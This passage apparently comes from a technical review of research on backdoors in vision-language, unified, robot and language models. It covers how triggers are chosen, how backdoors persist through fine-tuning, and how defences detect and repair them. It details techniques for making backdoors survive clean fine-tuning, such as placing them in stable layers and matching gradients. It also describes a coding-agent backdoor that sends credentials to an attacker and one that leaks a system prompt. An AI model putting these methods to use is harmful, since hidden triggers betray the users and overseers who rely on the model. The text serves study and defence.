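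Replacing a word suits short answers better, but it can only affect tasks in which that word matters. For example, a backdoor that turns "dog" into "cat" would not affect a summary of a court judgment that doesn't mention dogs. Turning "yes" into "no" would reach many more tasks, but it was not among the five replacements tested.

The wording of the request made little difference. Across four versions of the instruction, replacing a word worked 95% to 99% of the time and adding text worked every time. But the attack depended on training the image encoder. With the encoder frozen, success fell from 98% to 26% for a replaced word and from 100% to 48% for added text.

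Targets designed for classifiers don't always carry over to models that write text. In the same experiments, an adapted version of BadEncoder replaced the word 8% of the time and never added the text. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that BadEncoder worked at least 99.6% of the time in MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. However, it never produced the target in BLIP-2's captions, which became useless even without the trigger. So an attack on the encoder can control generated text, but the result depends heavily on the model and on how researchers adapt the attack.

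### When the attacker knows the task but not the data

An attacker might know that a model will write captions but not have the pictures its users will give it. This is easier than not knowing the task, because the attacker knows what the output will look like. Lyu, Yao and colleagues studied this case with an attack called VLOOD. They trained a backdoor on 3,000 clean pairs of pictures and text from one public dataset, plus a poisoned copy of each, and tested it on another public dataset. The trigger was a small pattern in the picture, and the target was a fixed phrase inserted into an otherwise normal caption or answer.

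VLOOD inserted the phrase in 99.7 to 99.9% of triggered captions on three datasets and in about 98% of answers to questions on two others. Simpler attacks succeeded about as often, but their main weakness was on clean pictures. On the COCO dataset of everyday photographs, a model with an ordinary patch backdoor inserted the phrase in 32.8% of captions for pictures without the patch. VLOOD never inserted it in captions for clean pictures.

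It adds three things to ordinary training. The first keeps the model's predictions on clean pictures close to those of the original model. The second keeps the vectors for the words in a poisoned caption close to the intended ones, and the third adjusts the balance between clean and poisoned examples during training. The table shows what each contributed on one caption dataset. Caption quality is the CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions. The original model scored 113.5.

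| Training | Phrase appears with trigger | Phrase appears without trigger | Quality of clean captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.9% | 62.7% | 111.9 |
| With clean predictions preserved | 0% | 0% | 114.0 |
| With poisoned captions preserved | 99.9% | 85.2% | 107.6 |
| With adjusted balance | 99.9% | 0% | 104.0 |
| All three | 99.9% | 0% | 115.0 |

Adjusting the balance stopped the false activations but lowered the quality of clean captions. Preserving the clean predictions without adjusting the balance removed the backdoor. Doing both kept the backdoor and restored caption quality, so lacking the original data did little to hinder this attacker.

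The datasets in these experiments were fairly similar, though, since most consist of everyday photographs. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, used training and test images that differed much more. They used an image generator to redraw the attacker's training pictures in an Expressionist or a Realist style, poisoned 5% of them, and tested the backdoors in OpenFlamingo on ordinary photographs, with the word "banana" as the target.

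| Trigger | Success on COCO after Expressionist training | Success on COCO after Realist training |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 7.68% | 14.32% |
| Picture blended over the whole image | 99.20% | 98.42% |
| Change to low image frequencies | 51.48% | 1.00% |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.84% | 0.86% |

Liang, Liang and colleagues conclude that a trigger carries over best if it is distinctive and doesn't depend on the picture's content. The model must also learn to rely on the trigger more than on the rest of the picture. The model detected the patch but attended more to its surroundings. Text triggers followed a similar pattern when the researchers shortened or expanded the questions in the training data. Unusual symbols carried over well, but a writing style did not.

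Their own attack, the multimodal attribution backdoor attack (MABA), places a yellow oval over the parts of a picture that matter most to the model's answer. They measured robustness by how much of each attack's success carried over to the user's data, with 1 meaning no loss. Averaged over three models and both styles, MABA scored 0.682, compared with 0.318 for the patch and 0.986 for the blended picture, an older trigger that is easier to see. On BLIP-2, MABA scored only 0.21 and 0.26 in the two styles.

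The paper also reports a 97% success rate for MABA at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. That test used a mixed collection of 350,000 examples, and the older attacks reached similar rates on it, so the result reflects the training data more than MABA. Mixing also helped the patch, which still worked well when up to 90% of the training pictures were redrawn and the rest came from the original set. An attacker may not need the user's data as long as some of the poisoned model's training pictures look like the ones it will process in use.

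## Whether the backdoor survives the user's fine-tuning

Even a well-chosen target is useless to the attacker if the user's fine-tuning removes the backdoor. In some published tests fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely, while in others it didn't weaken it at all. The result depends largely on which weights the user changes and whether the attacker prepared for those changes.

### Why clean data may leave a backdoor in place

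Fine-tuning corrects the errors a model makes on the user's examples. If the trigger is a rare string, the examples don't contain it, so the model never gives the attacker's answer during training and fine-tuning doesn't correct it. In a model with separate tables for input and output tokens, the trigger's row in the input table gets no gradient. But the layers that use this row also process every other word, so they do change, which can break the link between the trigger and the target behaviour by accident.

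Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this effect with an approximation. Let the backdoor loss be low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs. One step of clean training, with step size η, changes the weights from θ to θ′ and the backdoor loss to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}},$$

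where *G*<sub>bd</sub> and *G*<sub>cl</sub> are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Take an invented model with two weights and a clean gradient of (2, 0). If the backdoor gradient is (0, 3), the product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor alone. If it is (−1, 3), the product is −2, and a step of size 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by 0.02. If it is (1, 3), the same step lowers the loss by 0.02, so the user unknowingly strengthens the backdoor. Users take thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way, so the formula can't predict the final result.

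Zhan and colleagues tested this on language models that fix software bugs. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoored model sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The attack worked every time before the user's training. After 3,000 updates on clean examples of successful repairs, it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for solving further tasks, then left the rates almost unchanged at 7%, 20% and 8%. This may be because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, which rarely if ever include the malicious command when the trigger is absent.

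The researchers also varied the strength of the backdoor before the clean training. With the match between the gradients held roughly constant, the weakest versions still worked 23% of the time afterward and the strongest up to 95%. Better-matched gradients generally helped too. A backdoor designed for both strength and gradient match still worked 76% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model after both stages, but only 22% in the smallest model and 36% in the largest. In the largest model, planting even the ordinary backdoor cut the number of solved tasks from 101 to 20 out of 300, a drop that users would notice if they compared it with the original model.

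### Full updates, frozen layers and adapters

Training every weight of a large model is expensive, so many users train a small adapter instead. The most common type is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds a product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, the user trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4% as many. The factor *s* sets the strength of the update.

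Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, compared the two methods on models they had poisoned with film reviews. The user's clean data came from a different dataset of either short film reviews (SST-2) or product reviews. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

| Model and trigger | SST-2, all weights | SST-2, LoRA | Product reviews, all weights | Product reviews, LoRA |
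|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare string | 77.6% | 99.7% | 43.2% | 92.6% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 27.7% | 84.2% |
| RoBERTa, rare string | 13.8% | 99.7% | 46.1% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| LLaMA, rare string | 33.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 90.2% | 100% |

LoRA left the backdoor almost intact. Training all the weights always did better, but in LLaMA it hardly affected the backdoor on product reviews.

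The usual explanation is that a low-rank update is too simple to undo a backdoor. Luong and Chen argue that the main problem is its small size compared with the original weights, together with its direction. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that the correct label wins on triggered inputs if

$$s > \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}.$$

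Here σ<sub>pre</sub> and σ<sub>Δ</sub> are the largest factors by which the original weights and the update can stretch a vector. ρ<sub>bd</sub> measures how strongly the trigger pushes the model towards the target, and ρ<sub>eff</sub> measures how much more the update supports correct labels than it reacts to the trigger. With invented values of 0.4 for ρ<sub>bd</sub> and 0.2 for ρ<sub>eff</sub>, and σ<sub>pre</sub> ten times σ<sub>Δ</sub>, *s* would have to exceed 20.

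Experiments support this account. When the researchers multiplied a trained update by increasingly large factors, the attack's success rate stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply, although a factor of 128 also damaged clean accuracy. A modified adapter that was still low-rank reduced the success rate on SST-2 to between 2% and 17%.

The task may also have made LoRA seem less effective at weakening the backdoor than it would be on other tasks. The poisoned models classified the product reviews with 75 to 86% accuracy before any fine-tuning, so the adapter had little left to learn. A less familiar task would require larger updates, which might accidentally damage the backdoor more.

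Freezing some layers during fine-tuning protects any backdoor inside them. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user trained every layer. But if the user adds a new output layer, a backdoor can stop working even when all the poisoned weights are frozen.

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in CLIP, which can label a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors of written labels. A backdoor planted with an ordinary image patch made CLIP label 97.00% of triggered ImageNet pictures "banana". The rate fell to 0.19% when the researchers froze the image encoder and trained a new linear classifier on its vectors. The backdoor had tied the patch to the written label, while the new classifier learned from photographs of bananas, whose vectors may be quite different from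 those of the triggered pictures. The researchers' own attack moves the vectors of triggered pictures close to those of real pictures of the target, and it still worked 87.43% of the time with a new classifier.

OFA's users keep the attacker's output layer, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive the replacement of that layer. However, OFA is small enough for users to train all its weights. Users of larger unified models have more reason to train adapters instead, so a backdoor may be more likely to persist in those models.

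### Fine-tuning on different tasks

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tests language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers planted a backdoor that made the model refuse to classify a film review. They next trained the model on clean film reviews, as a cautious user might, and then on maths problems and short programming tasks. The table shows the results for the largest model under three versions of the last stage.

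| Last stage of training | Attack success on reviews | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on maths | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with some clean reviews mixed in | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

The backdoor weakened as the model got worse at the task the attacker had tied it to. Mixing in old data, a common way to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks, preserved both the model's performance on that task and the backdoor. Freezing weights also preserved both, but the model barely learned to program, so this is a weak test of whether the backdoor survives training on a new task.

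The study's main claim is that the backdoor persists at 99 to 100% in three models. For at least the two larger ones, that figure comes from training with the old reviews mixed in, so 67% is a better estimate for a user who wouldn't train on film reviews. This attack was also designed to persist, whereas an ordinary rare-token trigger in a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 87% to 4% after training on the clean reviews and to 2% after training on the other tasks.

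The design also favours the attacker in other ways. Poisoned examples made up 40% of the attacker's training data, and the user's datasets were small, with 5,000 maths problems and 467 programming tasks. The researchers also measured the attack only on the task used to plant it, as Xu and colleagues had done. In the main tests, that task was film reviews. When the researchers used maths problems instead, the backdoor still worked every time after both stages of training. Since a refusal fits almost any request, the researchers could easily have run a more useful test by adding the trigger to the user's new tasks.

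*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an unrelated task. Its backdoor makes the model reveal its system prompt once the input passes a certain number of tokens. The researchers planted the backdoor using programming requests, and it worked every time on requests slightly over the threshold. After the model was fine-tuned on clean data to sort news stories by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for an unpoisoned model.

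The 40% result is substantial because both the subject and the form of the answer changed. The user's data may have directly weakened the backdoor, since some news stories are long enough to reach the threshold and were paired with correct answers in training. This target depends less on the task than a film-review label does, because many applications have a system prompt. But it still requires free text, which OFA's prefix tree rules out in classification.

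### How attackers make a backdoor persist

The persistent attacks all tie the backdoor to something the user's fine-tuning is unlikely to disturb. Some put it in parts of the network that change little during fine-tuning. Others make it depend on features the clean task also needs, so updates that preserve the task tend to preserve the backdoor.

*Inject Once Survive Later* takes the first approach with INFUSE, an attack on robot models. The researchers fine-tuned clean models on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce movements or read the robot's own position. The researchers planted the backdoor only in the stable parts, using an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger. The table compares INFUSE's success after clean fine-tuning with that of BadVLA, an earlier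 attack.

| Model and test | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated LIBERO tasks | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulated LIBERO tasks | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated SimplerEnv tasks | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, real robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

BadVLA assumes the attacker has some control over the user's fine-tuning, so it is a weak test of whether the backdoor survives. INFUSE is more informative, and shows that survival depends on where the backdoor is planted. On the LIBERO tasks, the same kind of backdoor worked 42.2% of the time when the researchers planted it in the whole model, and 10.8% when they planted it in the parts that fine-tuning changes most.

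These attack success rates count failed tasks, adjusted for how often a normal model fails. On the real robot, a normal model put an object into a box in 18% of trials, and the backdoored model did so in 2% when the trigger was present. That gives an attack success rate of 1 − 2/18, or 89%, although the trigger caused only about 16 more failures per 100 trials. The attackers had trained the model to respond to the trigger with movements of their choice, but a count of failed tasks doesn't show whether the robot made those movements.

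How well this approach would work on OFA is uncertain. In the robot models, fine-tuning mostly changed the parts that produce movements. OFA's users add no such part, so their fine-tuning has to change the shared network more directly. An attacker might still find layers that change little, but nobody seems to have measured this in OFA.

*ATAAT* (2026) makes a similar argument about individual weights in robot models. Clean training mostly updates the neurons that the new task uses, so a backdoor in dormant weights should escape most of the changes. This works only if the user keeps those weights. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) examines distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one's outputs. Backdoors with ordinary artificial triggers worked almost every time in the old model but almost never in the new one, which had learned from clean pictures. Those backdoors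 used channels that contribute little to processing clean pictures. The paper's own backdoor uses channels that matter for clean pictures, and it carried over to the new model.

BadCLIP++ also takes the second approach, by placing triggered pictures near ordinary pictures of the target. After clean fine-tuning on pictures and captions, it still worked 99.99% of the time on ImageNet. The success rate of an ordinary patch fell from 97.00% to 64.52%, and that of the earlier version of the attack from 98.81% to 92.50%. Liang, Jing and colleagues prove that clean updates need not weaken such a backdoor, but the proof covers only small steps near the poisoned weights.

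The film-review study applied a related idea to the trigger. When the trigger's gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with those of the clean task, training on clean reviews left the success rate at 100%. At a similarity of 0.20, the same training reduced it to 70%. This helps explain why the old reviews mattered so much later, because the attacker had matched the backdoor to film reviews and nothing ensured that it would also match programming.

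Jin and colleagues showed that some backdoors become active only after the model is fine-tuned on clean data, so a user who tests the model only beforehand could miss them.

### How closely the tests resemble an unknown task

Most of these experiments keep the user's task close to the one that the attacker poisoned:

| Work | Attacker plants the backdoor with | User fine-tunes on | Attack measured on |
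|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | software repairs | other software repairs | software repairs |
| Luong and Chen, main tests | film reviews | other film reviews or product reviews | the user's reviews |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, main tests | film reviews | film reviews, then maths and programming | film reviews |
| Wen and colleagues | programming requests | news topics | long inputs with a system prompt |
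| *Inject Once Survive Later* | simulated robot tasks | other simulated or real robot tasks | the user's robot tasks |
| Liang, Jing and colleagues | pictures with captions | other pictures with captions | ImageNet labels |

The format often stays the same even when the data change. In the software experiments, the attacker didn't have the developer's examples but knew the subject and the program that formats the agent's inputs. The robot tasks all required a model to turn pictures and an instruction into movements. OFA's users can change the instruction as well as the data. None of these tests isolates the effect of changing the instruction.

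Luong and Chen also tested one larger change of task, planting a backdoor with film reviews and then fine-tuning the model to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Even when they trained every weight, triggered sentences got the target label 98.3 to 100% of the time. This appears to be the best evidence that a backdoor can persist into an unknown task.

The target was label 0, which usually means "negative" for film reviews and "ungrammatical" for the second task, so the stray string itself may account for some of these answers, as in the tests of BadPre. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the modified adapter reduced the rare string's success to about 5% in BERT and RoBERTa. The backdoor had therefore persisted in the fully trained models.

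The second complication is harder to avoid in a unified model. The backdoor carried over because both tasks used the same numbered output. OFA writes its labels as words, so a backdoor that produces "negative" would not automatically produce "ungrammatical". The attacker would need an answer that both tasks allow, such as "no".

The robot and CLIP experiments show that picture triggers can survive fine-tuning, and the language-model experiments show the same for text triggers. None of these experiments fine-tuned a unified model such as OFA or Liquid, where training on a text task could disturb a picture-triggered backdoor by changing the shared network. Fine-tuning OFA only on text would send no gradient to its image network, so the part that detects a picture trigger might remain intact while the part that acts on it changed.

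### Conditions for a fair test of persistence

The attacker should finish preparing the backdoor before anyone chooses the user's tasks. INFUSE doesn't fully meet this condition, because the researchers identified the stable parts using the same LIBERO task sets and some of the same kind of real-robot data that they later used for testing. These parts might well be stable on other tasks, but a fair test would choose the parts using one group of tasks and measure whether the backdoor persists on another.

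The user's training also has to be realistic, continuing until the poisoned model performs the new task about as well as a clean copy trained the same way. Otherwise, a backdoor may seem persistent only because the model has learned very little, as in the programming test with frozen weights. Researchers should test full updates, adapters and frozen layers separately, and say whether the user's data include examples of the originally poisoned task. They should also measure the attack's success rate at several points in training, because Zhan and colleagues found that it can rise and fall.

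Researchers should measure the attack on both the old and new tasks, leaving out inputs that would get the target label anyway. In a two-label test on tissue images by Jin and colleagues, one earlier attack scored 57.02% by the usual measure after fine-tuning, but the trigger changed the model's answer to the target label for only 1.89% of the images whose correct label was the other one.

Persistence, the attack's success rate after training divided by its success rate before, can hide the same problem. In the film-review study, a method that edits weights directly had a persistence of about 100% in the two larger models, but its success rates were 49 to 55% throughout. If its target was one of the two sentiment labels, an unattacked model would score about the same, and the apparent persistence might just reflect the share of reviews with that label.

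## Detecting and repairing a backdoor of unknown modality and task

Someone who downloads a unified model gets the weights and perhaps a description of how the publisher trained it. They don't know whether the model has a backdoor. If it does, the trigger could be a word, a phrase in the instruction or a pattern in a picture, and it could make the model change a label, add a link to a caption or draw a logo.

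Most of the protections described so far come too early to help this user. The model's builder decides whether to use cross-attention and whether to train on pairs in both directions, and the published RLHF result concerns poisoning that happens after RLHF. Any user can add clean examples to a prompt, but these only weakened the attack.

### What older defences assume

For each of a classifier's labels, Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any picture. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor, and the patch approximates the trigger. This is practical for ten digits or a thousand kinds of object, but a model that writes sentences has no list of labels to search, because the attacker's target could be any sentence.

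The search also assumes that the trigger is a small patch. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested InverTune, a defence for CLIP, when that assumption is wrong. InverTune guesses the attacker's target by applying a patch, then reconstructs the trigger and repairs the model. It correctly guessed "banana" when the trigger was a patch. When the trigger covered the whole picture but the target stayed the same, InverTune guessed "screen", and its repair lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 93.77% to 72.62%. With the correct target supplied, the same repair lowered it to 3.45%.

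Other methods need a clean copy of the model for comparison, as does Δ<sub>*T*</sub>, the measure of a backdoor's effect used throughout. A user who suspects that their copy of OFA was altered could get the original from Alibaba. But if the poisoned examples were in the publisher's training data, there may be no clean copy.

Simple repairs avoid all three assumptions, but they don't work well. Wei, Fan and colleagues tested several, using 100 clean examples, on 36 backdoors in three vision-language models. After further training, image triggers still worked 72.7% of the time on average, and triggers that included text worked 99.8% of the time. Removing half the weights before the training reduced these figures only to 53.7% and 94.8%. Removing the weights without retraining weakened more of the backdoors, but it lowered accuracy on questions about pictures by 9 to 13 points and ruined many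 captions.

### Defences during fine-tuning and use

A developer who trusts the downloaded model but not the fine-tuning data can try to stop the backdoor from forming. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, describe a method called RobustIT for models in which the developer trains only an adapter and the word vectors. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

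$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imc}} = \lVert H(x)-H(x')\rVert^2 + \lVert E(t)-E(t')\rVert^2.$$

Here *x* is a picture and *x*′ is the same picture with its colours slightly changed or flipped horizontally. *t* is the instruction and *t*′ is the same instruction with some words dropped or replaced by synonyms. *H* is the adapter and *E* is the word-vector layer. The penalty makes the model represent both versions alike, which should make it less likely to memorise an exact pattern. RobustIT also keeps a running average of how strongly each adapter channel responds and switches off the half with the strongest responses, since poisoned examples tend to produce unusually strong responses.

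Xun and colleagues used a small model called Otter and poisoned 1% of the training data with seven attacks. The table shows how often the trigger worked on captions for one dataset.

| Attack | Ordinary training | RobustIT |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| Wave pattern | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| Blended picture | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| Hidden, different in each picture | 84.8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised pixels | 60.9% | 0.1% |
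| Picture and words (TrojVQA) | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Optimised for vision-language models (VLTrojan) | 97.2% | 3.4% |

In a separate test on VLTrojan, the penalty alone reduced the attack's success rate from 81.92% to 3.28%, switching off channels alone reduced it to 7.96%, and the two together reduced it to 0.58%. Training took 14% longer. Caption scores mostly rose, even on clean data, so there was no obvious loss of quality.

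It isn't clear why the penalty works so well. A blended picture is still visible after a flip or a change of colour, so the penalty could teach the model to recognise the trigger in more forms. The tests cover only captioning, and none of the seven attacks appears to use text alone. RobustIT also assumes that the attacker can't alter the language model, so it can't protect against a backdoor already in the downloaded model. Screening the training data doesn't help there either, because someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training pairs to screen. When the pairs are available, the screening method in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) wrongly flags an average of 5.79% of clean image–caption pairs when set to catch every poisoned one.

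Once a model is in use, its operator can check each input. Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, start from the observation that a picture trigger makes a model nearly ignore the question. Their method, Trap on Text (ToT), runs each input twice, once normally and once with every token of the prompt replaced by a random one. If both answers share a phrase, the input is suspicious. ToT then compares how certain the model was each time, using the average entropy *H* of its predictions, which is low when the model strongly favours one next token:

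$$\text{gap} = \lvert H(a) - H(\tilde a)\rvert,$$

where *a* is the normal answer and *ã* the answer to the random prompt. In an invented example, a clean picture gives entropies of 0.2 and 3.0, a gap of 2.8, because the model doesn't know what to do with a meaningless question. A picture with the trigger gives 0.1 and 0.2, because the model is about to refuse in either case. ToT blocks suspicious inputs with a small gap.

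In tests with two models and two sets of questions about pictures, ToT cut the success rate of attacks using patches or blended pictures from 91 to 100% to at most 0.30%. Accuracy on clean inputs changed by no more than 0.01 points. Under three methods that try to clean the picture itself, the attacks still worked at least 69% of the time. When the attacker trained the model to vary the wording of its refusals, 3.78 to 4.54% of attacks still succeeded against ToT.

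ToT needs neither the model's weights nor clean data, but its entropy check needs probabilities, which a service that returns only text won't provide. Generating a second answer also roughly doubles the computation.

A more basic problem is that random replacement removes a text trigger along with the rest of the prompt, so the second answer would be normal and the input would look clean. Rong and colleagues didn't test a text-only trigger, but they did test a patch combined with the word "banana", and ToT reduced its success from 32.02% to 4.46%. Presumably the patch still affected the model after the word was removed. Text triggers usually dominate when both kinds are present, so this test leaves out the more likely case.

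The method may also raise false alarms in captioning, because a clean model might describe the picture no matter how garbled the request is. It could miss a backdoor that changes one word in an answer that otherwise depends on the question, such as "red" to "green".

### From one observed failure to a repair

Repairing the weights would protect every later user of the model. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024), an early method for general-purpose encoders, starts from a single misclassified input. In its setting, a company provides an encoder and a customer builds a classifier on it. The customer notices the misclassified input and sends it to the company, together with a correctly classified input of the same class.

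The company first has to find the trigger. It covers one part of the misclassified input at a time and measures how much closer the input's vector moves to that of the correct example. A clustering method then separates the parts that matter a lot from the rest, and the company treats the first group as the trigger. It retrains the encoder with three aims:

- The two reported inputs should get similar vectors.
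- Clean inputs should keep their old vectors.
- Adding the recovered trigger to a clean input should hardly change its vector.

The third aim extends the repair beyond the reported input. One backdoor worked 99.82% of the time before the repair, 2.39% after the full method, and 26.49% when the method omitted this aim. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 76%, and accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 0.10% to 73.38%.

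This last figure matters because a low attack success rate doesn't mean the model has recovered. Liu, Reiter and Gong also tried retraining only the customer's classifier. The attack success rate fell to 0.44%, but the classifier correctly labeled only 11.14% of pictures with the trigger and gave most of the rest a wrong label other than the attacker's.

The method also worked on language models with the fixed-vector backdoors POR and NeuBA. Attack success fell to 17–24%, which is roughly how often the two-label classifiers were wrong anyway. Across all the main tests, clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points.

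The repair's success depends heavily on the recovered trigger. When the attacker put the patch in a random place each time, the standard repair left the backdoor working 41.43% of the time. A version that also moved the recovered patch around reduced this to 3.50%. Someone also has to notice the first failure and recognise it as a mistake, which is much easier with a wrong label than with a slightly biased caption.

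### Repair without a known trigger

Two methods from 2026 search for whatever change disturbs the model most, rather than relying on a reported failure. Both then train the model to resist that change.

Wei, Fan and colleagues base theirs, called RACER, on how a token's vector changes from one layer of the language model to the next. For the token at position *t* in layer *l*, they measure the change in direction:

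$$I_t^{(l)} = 1 - \cos\big(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l+1)}\big).$$

In the backdoored models they examined, the trigger changed these values mainly in the deeper layers. An image trigger mostly affected the image tokens, and a text trigger mostly affected the text tokens.

An average over the whole input can hide this. Suppose an input has 576 image tokens and 24 text tokens, and a trigger word raises the average change among the text tokens by 0.5. The overall average rises by only 0.5 × 24/600, or 0.02. RACER therefore averages the two groups separately and gives text three or four times the weight of images. If *L*<sub>cons</sub> is the resulting score over the deeper layers, the repair solves

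$$\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}(\theta) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}(\theta,\delta)\Big].$$

The inner step searches for a small change δ to both the image and text input vectors that maximizes the score. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to lower the score, while the ordinary loss *L*<sub>std</sub> keeps the model's answers correct on 100 clean examples.

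The 36 backdoors had image triggers, text triggers or both, and made the model either refuse or add a fixed sentence. RACER reduced their average success rate from 98.6% to 1.1%, with 32 falling to zero. The most successful remaining backdoor, triggered by a blended picture in LLaVA, still worked 20.4% of the time. Where the attackers had trained a word and a patch together, RACER suppressed both, whichever one the model relied on.

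On models with no backdoor, the repair lowered accuracy on questions about pictures by about 2.5 points. This loss matters to a user who repairs every model they download as a precaution.

The repair is sensitive to its settings. With equal weights for images and text, refusal backdoors still worked 48.7 to 83.5% of the time. Including all the layers instead of only the deeper ones left average attack success rates of 12.6 to 51.1%. The researchers chose the text weight and the starting layer by hand for each model. A user who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor can't use the attack success rate to choose these settings, but could plant known backdoors in copies of the model and tune the repair on those.

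RACER is also untested against an attacker who knows about it and tries to keep the layers consistent while planting the backdoor. The main results omit accuracy on questions about pictures containing the trigger, the measure that showed that the classifier repair in *Mudjacking* had failed.

GARD, the method of Wang, Cai and colleagues, repairs the image encoder of CLIP. For each clean picture, it computes two changes that each push the picture's vector as far as possible from the original. One faintly alters the whole picture, by at most 8 steps out of 255 per colour value. The other adds a 32 by 32 pixel patch in the centre. Training then pulls the vectors of both altered pictures back to that of the original, while keeping the vectors of clean pictures close to those of their captions.

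The two changes expose different backdoors. For BadVision, whose trigger covers the whole picture, the faint change raised the probability of the attacker's target by 30.61 percentage points and the patch raised it by 0.03. For BadCLIP, whose trigger is a small patch in the corner, the faint change raised it by 0.11 points and the patch by 3.43. The patch used for probing was larger than the real trigger and in a different place, and the search used no information about the target. The attacker's target still gained more probability than any of the other 999 classes.

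GARD reduced the success rate of all six attacks to below 1% in both versions of CLIP tested. When GARD was run without the patch, BadCLIP still worked 99.84% of the time, and when it was run without the faint change, BadVision still worked 36.63% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training, which used only faint changes to the whole picture, left a yellow patch working 54.03% of the time in one version. This makes it more likely that image tokenizers retrained against invisible changes are also vulnerable to patches.

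The loss of clean accuracy depended on the encoder. It was at most 2.5 points for the Transformer version and up to 6.2 for the ResNet version. GARD also needs far more data than RACER, and the data must be clean:

| Pictures used for the repair | BadCLIP still works | BadVision still works |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean | 14.62% | 87.59% |
| 5,000 clean | 3.75% | 61.10% |
| 10,000 clean | 2.10% | 15.91% |
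| 20,000 clean | 0.82% | 0.63% |
| 20,000 clean and 1 poisoned | 19.03% | not tested |
| 20,000 clean and 2 poisoned | 68.68% | not tested |

Two poisoned pictures in 20,000 undo most of the repair, so using pictures scraped from the web would be risky. The repair pictures don't have to include the attacker's target, though. BadCLIP worked 0.03% of the time after a repair that used no examples of it.

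Wang, Cai and colleagues also tested two kinds of attackers who knew the method. One simulated a short repair while planting the backdoor, and the other trained the encoder to react less to the two changes. Neither backdoor worked more than 0.76% of the time after the full repair. The simulation used only two repair steps and a simplified gradient, so a more thorough attacker might do better.

### What is untested in unified models

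None of these five defences has a published test on a model that generates both text and pictures.

| Defence | What it needs | Triggers tested | Clean performance | Output of the tested models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xun and colleagues (RobustIT) | control of the fine-tuning | pictures, some with words | mostly improved | text |
| Rong and colleagues (ToT) | answers and token probabilities | pictures, one with a word | unchanged | text |
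| Liu, Reiter and Gong (Mudjacking) | weights, one recognised failure, clean data | pictures or text, in separate models | down by at most 2.5 points | vectors |
| Wei, Fan and colleagues (RACER) | weights, 100 clean examples | pictures, text and both | down by about 2.5 points on clean models | text |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues (GARD) | weights, 20,000 clean pictures | pictures | down by up to 6.2 points | vectors |

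RACER seems the easiest to adapt. It requires knowing which tokens belong to the picture, which is easy in Liquid because image tokens have their own block of the vocabulary. But RACER's search changes only the input, and its clean examples have text answers. ToBAC works through a picture that the model draws, so a repair would probably also need clean examples of image generation. Running RACER on the poisoned Liquid models would be an easy first test.

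Some backdoors may be outside the part of the model that a defence repairs. For example, a repair limited to how BAGEL reads pictures and writes text would miss the watermark backdoor, which is in the image-generating part.

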